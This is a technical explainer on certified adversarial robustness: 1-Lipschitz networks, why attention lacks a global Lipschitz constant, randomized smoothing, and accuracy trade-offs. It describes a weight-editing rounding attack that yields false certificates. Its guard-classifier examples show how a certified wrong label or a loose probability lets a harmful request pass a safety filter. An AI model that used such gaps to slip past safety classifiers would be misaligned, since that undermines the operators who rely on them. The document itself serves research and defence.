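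LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than that of BRONet at about the same size. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding synthetic images to the training data largely solved this problem. It also raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points, far more than switching to a LipNeXt of about the same size did.

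The radii (36/255, 72/255 and 108/255) are smaller than they may seem. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so brightening all of them by one level out of 255 moves the image by √3072/255 ≈ 0.22. Nobody would notice this change, but a certificate of radius 36/255 ≈ 0.14 doesn't cover it.

LipNeXt's main advance is scale. Earlier 1-Lipschitz models did poorly on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories, and gained little from more parameters.

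| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 0.14 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 0.14 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 0.14 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
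| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report a gain of 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 0.14. The 8-point gain is over a model about 40 times smaller. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt leads the best BRONet by only 0.5 points, although only BRONet had the help of generated images. The results do show that larger 1-Lipschitz networks keep improving. In a separate experiment with 400 of the ImageNet categories, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

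LipNeXt still seems to hold the record on ImageNet for this type of certificate. Brau and colleagues mention no newer 1-Lipschitz classifier in their October 2026 tutorial, and Chiron and colleagues tested LiST only on smaller datasets.

### Why standard attention has no global constant

LipNeXt borrows much from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but leaves out attention, their central component. An attention layer receives a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or image represented as lists of numbers. It multiplies all the tokens by a learned matrix and replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. To get the weights for a token, it multiplies that token with every token and applies a softmax to the products.

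The softmax itself is ½-Lipschitz, so the trouble comes from the multiplication. Consider three tokens that are single numbers, q, s and −s, and leave out the learned matrices. The new value of the first token is

(q · exp(q²) + s · exp(qs) − s · exp(−qs)) / (exp(q²) + exp(qs) + exp(−qs)).

At q = 0, all three weights are equal and the result is 0. If q increases slightly, weight moves from −s to s, and the slope of the result is (2s² + 1)/3. For s = 1 the slope is 1, for s = 10 it is 67, and for s = 100 it is 6,667. The slope grows with the square of s because s determines both how fast the weights shift as q changes and how far apart the values −s and s are. Since s can be any number, no single L covers every input.

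Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if we limit the size of the tokens, but the known bounds are large. Luo and colleagues review one that grows with the square of the input's size and contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens. This factor is 10,100 for a single layer with 100 tokens.

Several groups have changed attention to make it Lipschitz. One version computes the weights from the squared distance between tokens instead of their dot product, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, a transformer for images, compares the directions of tokens but not their lengths. It also replaces layer normalization, a standard component that divides by the spread of a token's numbers and so becomes arbitrarily steep as the spread approaches zero. The LipsFormer paper reports no certified accuracy.

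Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, compare certified models on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14. CertViT, which uses the distance-based attention, had 75.1% ordinary accuracy but 33.1% certified accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, its certified accuracy was 2.3%. Their model, LipShiFT, reached 63.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 65.2% with generated images, but like LipNeXt, it shifts parts of the image instead of using attention. A convolutional model with the same number of parameters reached 78.1% with generated images.

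*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention layers that work like steps of gradient descent, with a step size small enough to make each layer 1-Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs. The constant of 1 applies when one token changes and its context stays the same. A change to the context has its own constant, which can be larger, and an attacker who rewrites a whole prompt changes both the token and its context. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

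### Certificates and rounding errors

The proof of the margin certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a certifier that he, Tobler and Syeda had formally verified. The certifier uses exact arithmetic for its own calculations, even though the networks it certifies round.

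On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He found none when he searched around the certified test images at the standard radii, between 0.14 and 0.3. The results were different when he assumed an attacker who can edit the network's weights. He added 1,000,000 to every number in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But in practice, adding and then subtracting such large numbers leaves large rounding errors in the scores. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the certified radius that got a different label. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

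Murray solves this by bounding the rounding error separately and requiring a margin large enough to cover it as well. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements of the network before deployment recovered most of the loss.

Murray's results leave some doubt about LipNeXt's certificates, because Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in a 16-bit number format to save time. Murray ran much smaller networks in a somewhat more precise 16-bit format and found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009. Those radii are well below 0.14, but rounding errors can accumulate over more layers in a larger network.

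### A deployed example

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use Lipschitz networks to decide which particle collisions to record. Each second, the LHCb detector there observes about 30 million proton collisions and produces 4 terabytes of data, about 400 times more than the experiment can store. A system called the trigger selects what to keep, and everything it rejects is permanently lost.

*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues) describes two networks in the second stage of the trigger. They identify decays of particles that contain a bottom quark, replacing the decision trees used in earlier runs. Both are tiny by current standards, with four hidden layers of 16 to 64 units. One has 9 inputs and the other 17, all measured quantities such as momentum and the distance a particle travelled before decaying.

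The developers chose L based on the detector's known resolution, so that errors of that size can't change the score much. For the smaller network they show results with L = 1.75, so an error of 0.01 in one rescaled input can change the score by at most 0.0175. The bound makes it easier for physicists to estimate how detector faults affect their final measurements. The developers also required that the score never fall when certain inputs, such as momentum, rise. In simulations, the resulting network kept more of the unusually long-lived particles than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the rest. Delaney and colleagues credit this gain to the second requirement rather than to the Lipschitz bound.

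In the trigger, the bound on L limits how many collisions a small measurement error can move across the threshold, whereas in an image classifier it certifies individual predictions. The available storage determines the threshold. A collision that scores just above it can fall below it after such an error, but the bound ensures that only collisions with scores close to the threshold can cross it.

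### A certified label can be wrong

The certified radius depends on the margin and the Lipschitz constant, but not on the true label. Suppose a guard model gives a harmful request a score of 2.1 for "harmless" and 0.9 for "harmful". With L = 1, the certified radius is 0.85, and the certificate guarantees that the model will also misclassify every variant of the request within that distance as harmless.

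Chiron and colleagues define the certified radius as zero whenever the label is wrong. This definition is useful for scoring a model on test data, but an operator can't apply it to a new input because the true label is unknown. The largest LipNeXt model mislabels 43% of ImageNet test images at the setting for radius 0.14, and Hu and colleagues don't report how many of these wrong labels are certified.

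A certificate around a correctly labeled input can also cover inputs that should get a different label. If a refusal classifier has a certified radius of one edit around "I am not able to help", it must also label "I am now able to help" as a refusal.

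## How does random noise make a hard classifier smooth?

Randomized smoothing works with any network because it uses only the network's outputs, whereas a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant can't use many standard components, including ordinary attention. The method runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. The share of copies that get each label is a Lipschitz function of the input, even though the network's own label changes abruptly.

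### The smoothed probability

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call the original network the base classifier. It can be any function f that returns a label. The smoothed probability of "harmful" at an input x is

g(x) = P(f(x + ε) = "harmful"),

where the noise ε changes each coordinate of x by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. (From here on, σ is the size of the noise, not the sigmoid function.)

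The simplest example is a flat boundary, with every input on one side harmful and every input on the other side harmless. Let s be the signed distance from x to this boundary, positive on the harmful side. Only the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry a copy across it, so

g(x) = Φ(s/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The base classifier's label jumps at s = 0, while g rises gradually through 0.5. Its slope is largest at the boundary, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)). With σ = 0.5 this is about 0.80, and g takes a distance of 1.28 to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

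No base classifier can make g steeper than this. Take two inputs x and x′ at distance d. Their noisy copies form two overlapping clouds, and f gives a noisy copy the same label whichever input it came from. The smoothed probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the total variation distance between the clouds. The best way to tell the clouds apart is to cut halfway between them, which gives

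|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1 ≤ d/(σ√(2π)).

With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the probability can change by at most 0.08, even if f gives x and x′ different labels.

Published versions of this constant differ by a factor of 2. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, first prove a constant of √(2/π)/σ, which is twice as large as necessary. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, obtain the smaller constant by assuming that the base classifier's probabilities are Lipschitz. The overlap argument gives the smaller constant without this assumption.

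Smoothing can also change labels. Suppose a slab 0.1 thick is labeled "harmless" in the middle of a large harmful region. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of an input at the centre of the slab stays inside it only 8% of the time, so the smoothed label is "harmful". This change helps if the slab is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it reduces accuracy if inputs in the slab really are harmless.

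### From vote shares to a certified radius

Suppose σ = 0.5 and g(x) = 0.9. The label can't change until g falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.4. At the maximum slope of 0.80, this takes a distance of about 0.50. (With the larger constant, the result would be only 0.25.)

Cohen and colleagues prove a certified radius of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the smoothed probability of the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.9 this is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. The radius is larger because g can reach its maximum slope only where its value is 0.5. At higher values, g has to be flatter.

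| Smoothed probability p | Steepest possible slope of g at p | Radius from the maximum slope | Certified radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.773 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.351 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

The proof uses the worst possible base classifier. Among all base classifiers that label a share p of the noisy copies "harmful", the one that loses the most "harmful" votes when x moves in a given direction is the one whose harmless region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. After x moves a distance d, this classifier still labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the copies "harmful". That share stays above 0.5 as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

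The certificate is also the best possible if we know only p, since the base classifier might be this worst case. For a flat boundary, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary.

Salman and colleagues express this argument as a Lipschitz condition, in which Φ⁻¹(g(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for every base classifier. Φ⁻¹(g) starts at Φ⁻¹(p), falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and must reach Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 before the label changes, so the label is certified within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Like the signed distance, σ · Φ⁻¹(g(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and its sign gives the smoothed label.

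With more than two labels, let p₁ and p₂ be the smoothed probabilities of the winner and the runner-up. The certified radius is then

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The final label still jumps wherever the top two smoothed probabilities tie. If the boundary is flat, smoothing doesn't change any labels. An operator could instead return the label of one noisy copy of the input. The probability of each label would then be Lipschitz, but identical inputs could get different labels, as they can with a random threshold.

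### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute g exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their certification procedure has three steps:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 99.9%. If the bound is above 0.5, return the candidate and the radius that the bound implies. Otherwise abstain.

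The table shows how the number of copies affects the radius when σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p if 90% agree | Certified radius if 90% agree | Certified radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

Even when the vote is unanimous, the certified radius is limited, because we can't prove from a finite sample that p is 1. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius we can certify is about 3.8σ, and adding more copies increases it very slowly.

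Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This chance comes from the random noise, so the limit applies to every input, including one that an attacker chose. Certifying 10,000 inputs could therefore produce about ten false certificates.

Certification is slow. In 2019 it took 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Returning a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

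An attacker can make abstention much more common. Suppose again that p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, and the attacker moves the input by 0.6, which is inside the certified radius of 0.64. The certificate guarantees that "harmful" still has a majority, but that majority may be as small as 53%. A vote among 100 copies will then almost always be so close that the classifier abstains. The certificate therefore doesn't ensure that a classifier with a limited number of samples will return an answer.

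### The base classifier has to cope with noise

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it by 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194, while the certified radius at p = 0.9 is 0.64. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images may label such noisy copies almost at random, so few predictions can be certified.

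Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Their best ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Salman and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 56%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1, their method certified 38% of images instead of 22%. It also made votes less close, which reduced abstentions in certification at that radius from 29.5% to 5.8%.

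Adversarial examples for the base classifier itself helped less, even with noise added to them. This makes sense because the certificate depends on how the base classifier labels noisy copies of an input overall, not on its label at any one point.

Carlini and colleagues later (2023) removed the noise before classification. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary pretrained classifier then labels it. The same proof applies because the two networks together count as the base classifier, which can contain standard attention.

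### Uniform noise and an exact version

Gaussian noise suits Euclidean distance. For ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, uniform noise gives a simple certificate. If each coordinate receives independent noise drawn uniformly from −λ to λ, the smoothed probability has Lipschitz constant 1/(2λ).

This again follows from the overlap between the original and shifted noise ranges. Shifting one coordinate by δ moves a share δ/(2λ) of its noise range outside the original range. Adding these shares over all coordinates gives at most the total change divided by 2λ. With two labels, the certified radius is therefore 2λ(p − ½). For λ = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.8.

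Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ₁ Certified Robustness*, found a version that needs no random sampling. For each pixel, their method picks a splitting point s between 0 and 2λ. If s falls within the brightness range from 0 to 1, it divides the range in two, and the method replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If s is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 and carries no information. (This is the case where λ is at least ½. A smaller λ splits the range into more parts.)

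Two images produce the same altered copy unless a splitting point falls between their values for some pixel. For a pixel that differs by δ, the chance of this is δ/(2λ), and the chance that it happens for any pixel is at most the sum of these. This again gives the constant 1/(2λ), but without requiring the splitting points to be independent. The method can therefore draw one random number and add a fixed offset for each pixel to get its splitting point. With 256 brightness levels, that number has only 2λ × 255 possible values. For λ = 1, running the classifier once for each of the 510 values gives g exactly.

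This shortcut doesn't work with ordinary uniform noise. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two coordinates, where the base classifier outputs "yes" if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. If both coordinates receive the same noise, it cancels out of the difference, so the smoothed probability still jumps between 0 and 1, just as the label does.

On CIFAR-10, the exact method certified 51% of images at radius 2 and 36% at radius 4, compared with 47% and 27% for random uniform noise. At the highest noise level, it took 0.41 seconds per image, while random noise took 13.44. These radii are still small, since raising every color value in a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 255 moves the image by about 12 in this distance.

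Noise can also vary a transformation of the whole image. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, in *General Lipschitz*, randomly change properties such as brightness, contrast and position, which makes the smoothed probability Lipschitz in the size of the transformation. On ImageNet they certified 69% of images against brightness changes of up to 0.4 and 49% against shifts of up to 56 pixels. Combinations were harder. For modest changes of contrast, brightness and position together, the figure was 6%. They compute the bounds numerically from samples, so these certificates depend on the accuracy of that calculation as well as on the vote. (Text needs different noise again, such as random deletions of words.)

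### Limits in high dimensions

Smoothing gives much weaker guarantees for the largest-coordinate metric. With d coordinates, a guaranteed Euclidean radius of r implies a radius of only r/√d in that metric. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so Salman and colleagues needed a Euclidean radius of 0.435 to certify an image against changes of up to 2/255 in every coordinate. They achieved this for 68.2% of images. For 224 × 224 colour photographs, where √d is about 388, they certified 38.2% of images against changes of only up to 1/255.

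*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that changing the kind of noise can't remove the factor of √d, as long as the noise is independent and the same size in each coordinate. Its example is a base classifier that uses only the sum of the coordinates. The noise changes this sum by about σ√d, because random changes partly cancel. An attacker who adds *a* to every coordinate changes it by *a* × *d*, which exceeds the noise's change once *a* is larger than about σ/√d. For the photograph with σ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.0013, a third of one brightness level.

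Uniform noise is even worse here, because its largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Blum, Dick and colleagues extend the limit to every noise distribution, including ones with dependent coordinates, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020). They show that the noise must look almost the same after any change the certificate covers, which requires a variance proportional to d in nearly every coordinate. For example, certifying changes of 8/255 to the photograph at p = 0.99 with Gaussian noise requires σ ≈ 5.2, over five times the full brightness range.

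Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information in a high-dimensional image, but this depends on why the dimension is high. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of it. If an image becomes four times as wide and four times as high, √d grows by a factor of 4, but averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels also reduces the noise by a factor of 4. Higher resolution alone therefore shouldn't make the problem worse.

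Both limits also apply only to certificates that must hold for every possible base classifier. A certificate that uses more information about the network could exceed them.

### A smoother base classifier needs fewer samples

Smoothing works with any base classifier, but Delattre and colleagues show that a Lipschitz base classifier makes the estimate more precise. They average the base classifier's probabilities over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If the probability has Lipschitz constant L, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L². Salman and colleagues' result still applies, because it holds for any function with values between 0 and 1.

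For example, votes that split 90 to 10 have a variance of 0.09. With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.2, probabilities have a variance of at most 0.01. Delattre and colleagues use a confidence interval that narrows as the measured variance falls. With 10,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, their method subtracts about 0.013 from the average vote and 0.006 from the average probability.

One drawback of averaging probabilities is that it usually narrows the gap between the top two labels. A hard vote counts a probability of 0.6 as a full vote, which widens the gap but increases the variance. The paper calls this the Lipschitz-variance-margin trade-off. Its method tries several ways of turning scores into probabilities, from soft to hard, on a small preliminary sample. It then picks the one that gives the largest certified radius and applies it to a new sample.

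Delattre and colleagues also estimate the runner-up's probability separately, whereas Cohen and colleagues assume that one rival got all the votes the winner didn't. This matters when there are many labels. If the winner has probability 0.5 and the runner-up 0.1, Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains, but the formula that uses both probabilities gives a radius of 0.32 for σ = 0.5.

On ImageNet, Delattre and colleagues applied their method to the denoiser and classifier from Carlini and colleagues, using 10,000 copies of each image. The table gives certified robust accuracy in percent.

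| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 79.9 | 69.6 | 51.6 | 36.0 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Delattre and colleagues | 80.7 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 36.0 | 27.4 | 14.3 | 7.0 |

The gains range from zero to 2.3 points and require no retraining. Both rows use the same pretrained networks, with no constraint on the Lipschitz constant, so the gains don't directly measure the effect of a small Lipschitz constant.

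A separate experiment tested the constraint itself on a CIFAR-10 network with a known Lipschitz constant of 5. At radius 0.25, the network's Lipschitz certificate covered 27% of images, smoothing alone covered 28%, and a bound combining the two covered 39%. The Lipschitz certificate took 0.004 seconds per image, while the two methods that use noise each took 0.9 seconds.

Newer base classifiers have helped most at small radii. At radius 1.5, Salman and colleagues' much older network certified 38.2% of ImageNet images, slightly more than either method in the table, and at radius 2 it certified 28%. They used ten times as many noisy copies, which helps at large radii but probably doesn't explain the whole difference. They also trained the smoothed classifier directly, whereas the newer method uses a denoiser and a classifier that its developers trained separately.

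The largest LipNeXt model certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, less than half of what smoothing achieved. But LipNeXt's certificate requires only one run of the network and has no sampling error.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to improve the denoiser, use more information about the base classifier, or reduce the sampling.

A denoiser leaves distortions that an ordinary classifier hasn't seen in training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle them and reports significant gains over Carlini and colleagues' method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) adjusts the denoising for each image. On ImageNet, one variant had the highest ordinary accuracy of the methods compared. At high noise levels (σ = 1.5 and 2), it also had higher robust accuracy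 than Carlini and colleagues' method.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new certificate by assuming that the base classifier is locally Lipschitz. This assumption rules out the worst-case base classifier, which has a jump at its boundary, so it can narrow the gap between the certified radius and the robustness measured in experiments. However, the method has to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, and an underestimate could make the certified radius too large.

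The highest recent certified accuracy figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). Its method replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network near the input, and is nearly ten times as fast. For the sum-of-changes distance on CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3, compared with 72% and 43% for Levine and Feizi's exact method. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer ones depend on the approximation, while Levine and Feizi compute every vote. The approximation is most reliable close to the input, but noise moves nearly every copy of an image far from it.

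Certificates can also understate robustness, although this is hard to measure. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to a system that detects network attacks. Robustness to actual attacks exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 points, and the paper concludes that its confidence bound, based on 200 samples, is conservative. But the paper measured robustness only on inputs that the classifier originally labeled correctly, whereas certified accuracy also includes the inputs it got wrong. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so attacks aimed at the smoothed classifier might have succeeded more often.

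## What does smoothness cost in accuracy and model size?

Networks trained to be smooth usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs than ordinary networks do. Whether this loss of accuracy is avoidable depends first on how far apart the classes lie. If they are far apart, some classifier can label every input correctly with a wide certified radius, but no classifier can do this if a harmful input and a harmless one are almost identical.

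### How far apart are the classes?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the gaps between classes in four image datasets. For each image, it found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The table gives the smallest distances and the size of change researchers usually test.

| Dataset | Usual change ε | Closest two training images | Closest test and training images |
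|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

If all differently labeled images are more than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap, so a classifier can label every point in those balls correctly. All four datasets meet this condition.

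The paper then constructs a smooth classifier that does this. Suppose that inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Give each class i the score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and choose the class with the lowest score. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. For a member of class y, the score f_y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. After a move of less than r, f_y is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106 and 1/r is about 9.4. A modest Lipschitz constant is therefore compatible with perfect accuracy, even after changes three times the usual size. The paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent.

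The construction needs every possible member of each class, but a developer has only the training images. Using those instead gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, report that nearest-neighbour classifiers reach only about 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A gap between the classes guarantees that a smooth and accurate classifier exists, but not that a developer can find it.

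A gap between finitely many images is also weak evidence of a gap between the classes. Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly always far apart, whatever their labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, note that points drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, so a function with a modest Lipschitz constant can fit any labels. *A Closer Look* acknowledges that the true classes may come closer together than its samples do, but argues that such close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

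Label noise is a further complication. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate that appears with different labels. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Including a duplicate with conflicting labels makes the smallest distance between classes zero, and no classifier can match both labels. However good the classifier is, its boundary also has to pass close to truly ambiguous inputs, such as a digit that half of readers take for a 4 and half for a 9. Curated benchmarks contain few such inputs, and *A Closer Look* warns that results on these benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

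### What training achieves in practice

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* also trained networks in several ways and compared them. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause mistakes. TRADES penalizes changes in the network's output near each training image. The last column gives the steepest change in scores that a search found within ε of each test image, averaged over the test images. The true local constants may be higher.

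| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Measured local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 8 |

The smoother networks lost about nine percentage points of accuracy, nearly all of it on new images. The TRADES network without dropout was 98.9% accurate on its training images and 91.2% accurate on them under attack, but this accuracy and robustness didn't carry over to the test set. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test results but barely changed accuracy on unattacked images.

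Smoothness did not reduce accuracy on handwritten digits. The larger of two networks had 99.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 99.6% with TRADES, which also gave 98.7% accuracy under attack. The drop in accuracy that comes with smoothness on CIFAR-10 thus seems to be due at least partly to the difficulty of learning the task from 50,000 images, and better training methods or more data could make it smaller.

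### The most accurate and the most robust network

Limiting the slope of the score doesn't limit the shape of the decision boundary, because the signed distance to any boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score that is zero on that boundary. But Béthune and colleagues prove that the most accurate 1-Lipschitz function can be very different from the most robust one.

A binary classifier can choose between the labels y = 1 and y = −1 by the sign of a 1-Lipschitz score f(x). Its accuracy is highest when it chooses the more likely label at every input. Among the scores that do this, the signed distance to the decision boundary gives the largest certified radii, and each radius equals the input's true distance to the boundary.

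Béthune and colleagues define the most robust network as the one with the highest average certified radius, counting a radius as negative if the label is wrong. This average is the mean of y · f(x). The function that maximizes it (with both classes weighted equally) is known from the theory of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the inputs of one class would have to move to become those of the other. This function can be very inaccurate, because for any ε above 0, there are two classes with no inputs in common for which every function that maximizes the average mislabels more than ½ − ε of the inputs.

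A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that harmful and harmless inputs are equally common and lie at four points on a line.

| Position | Share of harmless inputs | Share of harmful inputs | Signed distance | x − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | – | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 40% | – | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | – | 60% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With boundaries halfway between the points, the signed distance labels every input correctly and has an average radius of 0.5. The score x − 0.5 has an average radius of 0.7, the highest possible, but it misclassifies the harmless inputs at 2, a fifth of all inputs, as harmful. Its average is still higher because the large radius at 3 outweighs the errors at 2.

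The temperature in the training loss determines where a network ends up between these extremes. With temperature t, the cross-entropy loss for one example is

ln(1 + exp(−y · f(x)/t)).

When t is large, this is approximately ln 2 − y · f(x)/(2t), so minimizing the average loss means maximizing the average radius. When t is small, the errors dominate, so training approaches the highest accuracy. (Béthune and colleagues use τ = 1/t, so their scale runs in the opposite direction.)

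Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the default temperature of t = 1. If two inputs with different labels are 1 apart, the best balanced scores are 0.5 and −0.5. At t = 1, the average loss is then 0.474, even though the network classifies both inputs correctly. That is not far below the 0.693 it would get by giving both labels equal probability. At t = 0.1, the loss is 0.007. An unconstrained network can push the loss towards zero by making its scores ever larger, but Béthune and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant then grows without limit.

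In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues trained small 1-Lipschitz networks with 0.4 million parameters and varied the settings of three losses, which could make each network more accurate or more robust. They report that, with well-chosen settings, such a network reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, whose developers trained it for certified radius. A Lipschitz network's low accuracy may therefore reflect what its developers chose to optimize.

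### When the true chance changes fast

A Lipschitz bound can also make a classifier's probabilities wrong while leaving its labels right. Suppose that the true chance of "harmful" differs by Δ between two inputs at distance d. If the stated probability has Lipschitz constant L, it can differ by at most Ld. The errors at the two inputs must then add up to at least

Δ − Ld,

so at least one of them is (Δ − Ld)/2 or more.

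For example, suppose two requests are 0.1 apart, their true probabilities of being harmful are 0.05 and 0.95, and the classifier's Lipschitz constant L is 2. The classifier's probabilities for the two requests can differ by at most 0.2, so its errors add up to at least 0.7. If it splits the error evenly, it gives 0.4 and 0.6. Both labels are still correct at a threshold of 0.5, but an operator who blocks requests at 0.8 would let the harmful one through.

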